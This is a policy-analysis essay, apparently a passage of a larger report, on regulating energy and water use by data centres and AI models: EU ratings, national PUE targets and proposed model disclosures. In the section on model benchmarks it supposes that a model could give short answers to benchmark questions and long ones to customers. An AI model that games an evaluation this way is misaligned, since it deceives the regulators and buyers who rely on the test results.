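None of the measures in the table applies to AI models. Even Beyer and Barragán's bill, which names AI training and inference, would collect reports on buildings. California considered a rule for models. In January 2025 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 222, which would have made developers publicly report the energy they use to train a model, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 222* (2025). It would also have let the Energy Commission set efficiency requirements for data centres. AB 1577, the law Bauer-Kahan got passed in 2026, contains neither provision.

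Missing data could also explain why these laws leave out models, since a model's footprint is harder to measure than a building's. But people who live near a data centre can rally outside city hall and stop it, whereas nobody lives near a model, so nobody has a similar reason to protest about the energy used to train a chatbot.

### Money, construction or the environment?

Voters and politicians may care about costs more than the environment. The House vote and Sherrill's promise on electricity rates both suggest this. CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) describes the seven laws as an attempt to make the industry "pay its own way". If costs are the main concern, these laws are closer to consumer protection than to environmental regulation, and they are weaker evidence on whether environmental harms attract rules once they are near.

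Cost doesn't explain the local bans very well, though. A utility usually spreads its costs across a whole region, so a town that turns away a data centre may still pay for one twenty miles away, and it also loses the tax revenue. People who vote for a ban probably care about noise, water, land or the look of the place, and some may dislike AI or the companies behind it.

Polling suggests that people have all these motives. In a July 2026 survey by the Public Policy Institute of California, cited by Maxwell, nearly three-quarters of Californians opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 63% were concerned about the environmental effects of building more.

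The timing may also be partly due to companies building more data centres. California has nearly 300 and another 54 planned, according to Pew Research Center figures that Maxwell cites, and each new project gives more people a reason to object. But construction can't fully explain the timing, because it was already speeding up before Newsom's veto. Pacific Gas and Electric, the state's largest power supplier, had reported a 40% jump in requests to connect data centres in spring 2025, according to San Jose Inside's *California Lawmakers Send AI Regulation Bills to Newsom*. More building probably led to rules only once it had angered enough voters, and an election year gave those voters more influence.

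The industry's main argument hardly changed over that period. In 2026 the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, still warned that regulation would make California less competitive. The argument worked on Newsom in 2025 but failed a year later, which suggests that the outcome depends less on what companies want than on whether anyone is organised against them.

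### Ireland's overloaded grid

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015, 14% in 2021 and 22% in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. In November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, the energy regulator responded to the risk of blackouts by telling grid operators to consider a data centre's location and whether it could supply its own power before connecting it. New data centres around Dublin have struggled to get a connection ever since.

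Ireland restricted data centres when they threatened the electricity supply, long after anyone could have calculated their emissions. This supports the idea that governments act on near harms first. The rule also shows how protecting people from one harm can worsen another. Some developers responded by arranging to burn gas on site, which eased the pressure on the grid but still produced carbon dioxide.

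In December 2025 the regulator replaced the policy. New data centres must now provide generation or storage to match their demand and, after a transition of several years, meet 80% of their annual electricity use with new renewable power generated in Ireland. Ireland therefore addressed emissions about four years after it dealt with blackouts, by adding a condition to the grid connections that developers badly wanted.

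## Can a rule outlast the technology it was written for?

The EU has required energy labels on refrigerators since the 1990s. By the 2010s so many models had reached class A that the EU had added A+, A++ and A+++, which made it hard to tell an excellent model from an ordinary one. In 2021 it tightened the thresholds and went back to plain letters. EU law now requires the Commission to review an appliance label once it estimates that 30% of sales are in class A, or 50% in classes A and B, if further progress is likely.

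The label survived because the EU could move the thresholds. Legislators have other ways to prepare for change, such as requiring a result without prescribing the means, setting a review date, or leaving technical details to secondary law. The pacing problem is a good argument against a law that fixes one number forever, but a weaker one against a law that officials can easily update. The EU's new rating scheme for data centres is a useful test because it combines grades, review dates and secondary law.

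### Grades for buildings

The scheme gives each data centre of 500 kilowatts or more one grade for PUE and one for WUE. The thresholds below come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), a draft from March. A revised draft in July left them unchanged, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026).

| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kilowatt-hour) |
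|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 1.15 | Up to 0.1 |
| B | Above 1.15, up to 1.25 | Above 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | Above 1.25, up to 1.35 | Above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | Above 1.35, up to 1.5 | Above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | Above 1.5, up to 1.7 | Above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | Above 1.7, up to 1.9 | Above 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | Above 1.9 | Above 1.0 |

Most operators failed to file their first reports to the EU's database. The sites that were reported had an average PUE of 1.36 and WUE of 0.58, which would each get a D. Sites above 10 megawatts averaged a PUE of 1.21, which is a B. Google's breakdown of the energy behind a Gemini prompt implies a PUE of about 1.09, well within class A. If many new AI data centres are that efficient, class A could fill up as quickly as it did for refrigerators.

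Each datacentre will have its own public label online that software can read, according to the Green Web Foundation's *What should sustainability standards for datacentres be in Europe*. The European database will generate the labels automatically each year, with the first due by 15 August 2027. They will include the site's region, size category, opening date and electricity sources, how much cooling the local climate requires, and whether the site is ready to supply waste heat.

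*EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that none of this limits how much electricity a site may use. But a bad grade could be expensive. Linklaters expects lenders and public buyers to use the labels, and the credit rating agency Moody's has warned that a low grade could affect an operator's borrowing terms, according to ServerNews' *Брюссель наконец запустит систему оценки экоустойчивости дата-центров Евросоюза* (2026).

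The European Parliament and the Council had two months to reject the finished regulation after the Commission published it on 21 September 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports. They couldn't amend it, but either could ask for another two months. Counted from publication, the first two months ended on 21 November. No objection or extension had been reported by early December.

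### Definitions that can change in months

The directive behind the scheme took 26 months to pass, from the Commission's proposal in July 2021 to September 2023. It left the details of the rating to secondary law, which is quicker to adopt. The Commission published a draft of the rating scheme in March 2026, revised it in July and completed the final version in September.

The July revision changed how operators can count renewable electricity. Operators can buy certificates, called guarantees of origin, which show that a renewable plant somewhere generated a given amount of electricity. Under the March draft, where suitable certificates were available, the plant had to be in the same electricity market zone as the data centre and generate the power within the same 15 minutes as the data centre used it. In July the Commission relaxed this for the basic indicator, so a data centre could again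 cover a winter night's consumption with certificates from a summer afternoon. It kept stricter conditions for a separate indicator and added nuclear power.

Another change affects PUE itself. Operators must now measure computing energy at the server racks instead of at the power distribution units that feed them. Linklaters expects this to improve PUE values. The measurements may become more accurate, but the ratio itself should get slightly worse, because any electricity lost between the distribution unit and the rack now counts as overhead. Take a site that draws 135 gigawatt-hours, of which 100 reach the distribution units and 99 reach the racks:

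135 ÷ 100 = 1.35, class C

135 ÷ 99 = 1.36, class D

Only the position of the meter at the site has changed. Officials can use small changes like this to keep a rule up to date, but also to weaken or tighten it with little public attention. In 2024, the Commission used the same kind of secondary law to make individual sites' figures confidential.

Officials may also leave a flexible procedure unused. Since August 2024, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to set a method for measuring models' energy use, but the Commission still hasn't set one.

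The Commission must review the rating scheme by 31 December 2028 and every three years after that. According to Linklaters, the review can consider a combined sustainability score, indicators for the computing equipment and partial auditing of the reported data. By the first deadline, the database will have issued only two rounds of labels. On the IEA's projection, consumption by AI-focused data centres will almost double in the three years between reviews. A trigger like the one for appliances, which depends on how many products reach the top classes, would respond better to sudden change than a fixed date.

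### A bigger site with a better grade

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026), in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI*, argue that the two ratios can make a growing environmental burden look like progress. Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year for computing at the average PUE of 1.36. Its owner then expands it to 300 gigawatt-hours of computing and installs better cooling, which brings the PUE down to 1.15:

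100 × 1.36 = 136 gigawatt-hours, class D

300 × 1.15 = 345 gigawatt-hours, class A

The site now draws two and a half times as much electricity, and its grade has risen from D to A. Even the overheads have grown, from 36 gigawatt-hours to 45. Water use can also rise while the grade improves. At a WUE of 0.58, the original site uses 58 million litres and gets a D. If the larger one brings its WUE down to 0.2, it uses 60 million litres and gets a B. The label would hardly show the expansion, because both versions of the site would be in the EU's top size category, which covers everything above 10 megawatts.

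Onitiu and colleagues also argue that the ratios encourage expansion. Because more efficient servers don't improve PUE, an operator that wants a better score has to keep investing in cooling, and advanced cooling is typically designed for larger and denser AI systems. They call the result an "efficiency paradox", in which good scores depend on building bigger sites that strain local electricity and water supplies.

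The arithmetic is right, but the claim about incentives is less convincing. An operator that installed the same cooling and kept its computing at 100 gigawatt-hours would also get an A, and it would save 21 gigawatt-hours a year. Companies are expanding because they expect people to use more AI, and they are unlikely to triple a data centre to improve its grade. Large sites do tend to have better ratios, and therefore better grades, but this doesn't mean the scheme causes them to grow.

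The paper proposes three remedies. Operators would have to show the trade-offs behind an improvement, such as evaporating more water to lower a site's PUE. The EU would judge improvements against a baseline that reflects real environmental gains and local water shortages. In the example, the label could then show an extra 209 gigawatt-hours next to the A. Officials would also monitor whether efficiency gains were shrinking and whether growth in demand was cancelling them.

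The baseline would be the hardest of these to keep up to date. If a site stored company files in 2024 and trains AI models in 2027, comparing its consumption in the two years reveals little about its efficiency. The Commission would have to decide when a change of use justifies a new baseline, and operators would have a reason to ask for one often.

### What PUE is good for

PUE's defenders can reply that it is meant to separate the building's energy use from the computing's, not to measure total consumption, so an operator doesn't get a worse score just because its customers are busy. A single site's total can also mislead. If a company closes three data centres like the original one and moves all their work to the larger site, total consumption falls from 408 gigawatt-hours to 345, even though consumption at the surviving site rises sharply.

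The ratio also takes little extra work to collect. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the chosen indicators are the "most pertinent" and create "no additional burden", because operators already report the underlying data. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, who co-wrote *Assessment of next steps to promote the energy performance and sustainability* (Hinterholzer, Hintemann and Beucker, 2025) for the Commission, expects the label to help customers choose data centres that meet their requirements.

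These are good reasons to keep PUE, but not to publish it without the total. A label with both would show that the site in the example is well designed but puts a much bigger load on the grid.

Neither figure would show whether the servers are efficient. The industry partly agrees with the academics on this point. In *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), the Uptime Institute criticises the draft for leaving out the efficiency of computing equipment, though it expects most operators to accept the label. In *Proposal for the draft EU sustainability rating scheme for data centres* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE had asked for a rating that covered both the building and its computing equipment from May 2027.

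Fast technical change is a real obstacle to grading servers. Officials need a unit of useful computing, which the EU still lacks for AI chips, and a unit designed around today's chips might not suit the next generation. Officials had no such difficulty with the building, because they can measure its performance with electricity and water meters.

### Finland, Spain and liquid cooling

In the press release *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), the trade association CCIA Europe objects that the final scheme applies the same criteria in Finland and southern Spain. A document that accompanies the label explains how climate affects PUE, but the grade is not adjusted for climate.

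Whether this is unfair depends on what the grade is for. It should allow for the weather if it is meant to compare engineers' skill, but a uniform scale is better if the aim is to influence where companies build, because a site in a hot place needs more energy for cooling. But PUE is a poor guide to how emissions compare between countries. Poland's electricity is 17.6 times as carbon-intensive as France's, so an A-rated site in Poland would emit about 15 times as much as a D-rated site in France that did the same computing.

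Peters also argues that the water grade could push operators towards cooling that uses more electricity. The trade-off is real. Suppose a site with 100 gigawatt-hours of computing can choose between two systems (the numbers are illustrative):

| Cooling | PUE | WUE | Total electricity | Water on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 1.15 (A) | 1.0 (F) | 115 gigawatt-hours | 100 million litres |
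| Dry | 1.30 (C) | 0.1 (A) | 130 gigawatt-hours | 10 million litres |

Dry cooling saves 90 million litres of water at the site but uses another 15 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Generating that electricity would take about 47 million litres of water elsewhere, based on the average for American power stations that Jegham and colleagues use. Dry cooling is probably still the better choice in a region short of water, but probably not in a wet region with coal-fired electricity. Two separate grades at least show this trade-off, which would be hidden by the combined score that the 2028 review may consider.

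Technical change could make PUE itself less useful. The fans inside servers count as computing equipment, while the pumps of a liquid cooling system may count as part of the building. Suppose a site uses 100 gigawatt-hours for computing, including 8 for fans, and 15 for everything else. If it replaces the fans with pumps that use 2 and nothing else changes, its total energy use falls from 115 gigawatt-hours to 109. Because its computing energy falls to 92, however, its PUE rises from 1.15 to 1.18 and its rating drops from A to B. Liquid cooling often reduces other overheads too, which may more than offset the increase. Regulators can also set separate criteria, and Nordqvist reports that Singapore's regulators have set a benchmark for liquid-cooled sites.

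### Minimum standards, but not before 2027

The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards for data centres, which would be the EU's first binding limits on their performance. A public consultation runs until 14 December 2026, and a proposal is due in the second quarter of 2027. The Commission has not decided what the standards would require, according to ServerNews.

The European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres* describes a supporting study that uses data from the first two rounds of reporting. The study began at the end of January 2026 and will take about 24 months, but the Commission plans to publish its proposal more than half a year before the study ends. This suggests the Commission is willing to act before it has complete information.

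The proposal will still have to go through the Parliament and the Council. If that takes as long as it did for the directive, the law will pass in the summer of 2029, and operators will then need time to comply. Data centres in the EU used about 68 TWh in 2024, and the IEA expects them to use 114 TWh in 2030, according to The Brussels Times. If consumption grew at a steady rate, it would be about 54% above its 2024 level when the law passed.

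Meanwhile, the Commission wants companies to build data centres faster. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on 26 November that a leaked draft agreement would speed up this expansion but leave new environmental commitments voluntary. Many new sites will therefore open before any minimum standard applies.

A standard that cut the average PUE of EU data centres from 1.36 to 1.15 could reduce their projected 2030 consumption from 114 TWh to about 96 TWh. This large saving, roughly 18 TWh a year, would still leave consumption 42% above the 2024 level. The real saving would be smaller, because the IEA's projection probably already assumes some improvement in PUE.

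Fast technical change can't explain why the EU has no such standard yet. An industry group introduced PUE in 2007, fifteen years before the release of ChatGPT, and engineers have measured it in much the same way ever since. The average PUE in the Uptime Institute's yearly global surveys of operators also stayed between 1.54 and 1.59 from 2020 to 2025, so a limit set in 2020 would still have made sense five years later.

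### Germany, Japan and China

Onitiu and colleagues note that China, Singapore and Germany already have PUE targets of around 1.2 to 1.3, close to the current EU average.

| Country | PUE target | When it applies | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (act as passed in 2023) | 1.2 for new sites; 1.5 and later 1.3 for existing ones | New sites: from July 2026, with two years to comply. Existing sites: July 2027 and July 2030 | None yet |
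| Japan | 1.4 for operators covered by its energy conservation law | 2030 | Too early to judge |
| China (2024 plan) | 1.25 for new large sites, 1.2 in national computing hubs; national average below 1.5 | End of 2025 | National average already about 1.48 in 2023 |

Germany's limits are the clearest, but they take effect late. A data centre that opened in July 2026 has until July 2028 to reach 1.2, almost five years after the act passed. Operators have known the limits since 2023 and may already be designing for them, but that effect is hard to measure. A fair test would compare sites that open in Germany after July 2026 with similar new sites in neighbouring countries that have no limit.

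Japan bases its targets on what the best companies already achieve. Its benchmark system generally aims for the level that the top 10% to 20% of an industry has reached and gives other companies several years to catch up. A related programme, Top Runner, sets standards for appliances and computers based on the most efficient products on the market. This approach handles technical change well because officials don't have to predict what engineers will be able to do.

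Top Runner's results also show how hard it is to tell whether a rule caused an improvement. The Japanese government expected the energy efficiency of computers to improve by 83% between 1997 and 2005, and it reported a 99% improvement. Chips were getting better so quickly that most of this would probably have happened without a standard. Refrigerators are a better test because progress there was slower. Their efficiency improved by 55%, compared with the government's forecast of about 30%.

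China has tightened its targets as technology improved. In 2021 it required new large data centres to reach a PUE of 1.3, and in 2024 it lowered the limit to 1.25. The target for the national average was much less demanding, since by Chinese figures the country had met it before the government announced it. The limits for new sites may have had more effect, but large new sites have also become more efficient in countries without limits.

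So there is little proof that these targets have saved energy, but better evidence that governments can write and update them. All three governments set a number, gave companies time to reach it and let them choose their cooling systems, without having to know which AI models the buildings would run.

The benefit is limited for the same reason. A site that improves its PUE from 1.5 to 1.3 cuts its electricity use by 13%. If its computing grows by 13% a year, the rate at which the world's data centres grew between 2018 and 2025, its electricity use returns to its original level in about fourteen months.

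### Annual totals for AI services

Rules for models have to cope with faster change. Ebert and colleagues propose requiring companies to disclose how much energy their models use in inference, how the models perform on standard benchmarks and where the computing takes place. The simplest version of this requirement would be an annual total of energy, carbon and water for each service.

An annual energy total would have remained useful despite the changes of the past few years. When a chatbot starts to reason at length or adds video, its total goes up, whatever happens to the energy per token. The company also wouldn't need to define a typical request.

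The definition of a service is the weak point. Suppose a travel company sells an AI agent that calls models from three developers, and those calls use 10 gigawatt-hours a year. The public total is 20 gigawatt-hours if the travel company and the developers all report that energy, and zero if each side leaves the reporting to the other. A rule could avoid both errors by requiring whoever runs the servers to report the energy and pass the figure on to their customers.

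Annual totals would also miss computing that moves out of data centres. If a phone maker moved a billion requests a day, at 0.3 Wh each, from its servers to people's phones, its reported consumption would fall by about 110 gigawatt-hours a year. The phones would use some electricity instead, but nobody would report it. Models that anyone can download raise a similar problem, because no single company knows how much people use them.

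### Benchmarks and labels for models

A benchmark such as the AI Energy Score tests every model under the same conditions, so it allows fairer comparisons than companies' own figures. But the chip and tasks used for the test go out of date. A test of short text answers is a poor guide to the energy used by an agent that works for an hour. Officials could replace the test every year or two and run a few old models on each new version to keep results comparable across versions.

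Companies could also tune their models for the test, just as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. A model could give brief answers to the benchmark's questions and long ones to customers. Regulators could make this harder by keeping the questions secret and checking the results against the energy the service uses in practice.

A label would let buyers understand benchmark results at a glance. An A-to-G label for text models could, for example, allow each class five times as much energy as the one above it. On that scale, a model that used 30 times as much energy with reasoning as without it would fall two classes, for instance from B to D, and one that used 700 times as much would fall four. Many services now adjust the length of reasoning to each request, so one product could deserve several grades depending on the request.

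The label could use the average mix of requests over the past year, but then it would describe last year's product. The AI Energy Score label avoids fixed thresholds by awarding one to five stars relative to other models for the same task. As more efficient models appear, an older one can lose stars without having changed. This keeps the label current, but buyers have to check when a model got its stars.

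Ebert and colleagues also want users to have a right to choose models optimised for low environmental impact. Identifying those models would require a benchmark, so this right would share the benchmark's problems. Their proposed right to switch off unnecessary AI features would stay workable for longer because it doesn't depend on measurement. It would become hard to apply only if companies stopped offering versions of their products that work without generative AI.

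### Collecting the ingredients

In April 2026 the Commission surveyed companies about a different approach. *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Commission asked which data companies could supply for both training and inference, including the number of computing operations and their numerical precision, the equipment's power draw and load, the hardware's type and location, and the data centre's overheads. The Commission also asked which indicators of AI performance would be suitable.

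Some of these figures would soon become misleading as the sole basis for a rule. Newer chips can do many calculations with less precise numbers, which takes less energy per operation. Training two models with the same number of operations could therefore take very different amounts of electricity, and a threshold based on operations would become less meaningful with each generation of chips.

Together, though, the figures would stay useful longer than any single ratio. If officials recorded the energy, location, hardware and amount of work done, they could calculate energy per token this year and energy per completed task in two years, and apply the new measure to old models. The EU's database of data centres already allows this for buildings. It holds each site's total energy, computing energy and water use, so the Commission could replace PUE with another ratio without asking operators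 for new data.

The main difficulty is that one company rarely has all these figures. A developer that rents servers knows how many operations its model performs but may not know how much power the machines draw. The cloud company knows how much power they draw but not what the model was doing. A rule that required only developers to report would leave gaps, and each new layer of suppliers would add more. A lasting rule would also have to require cloud companies to give developers the figures they need.
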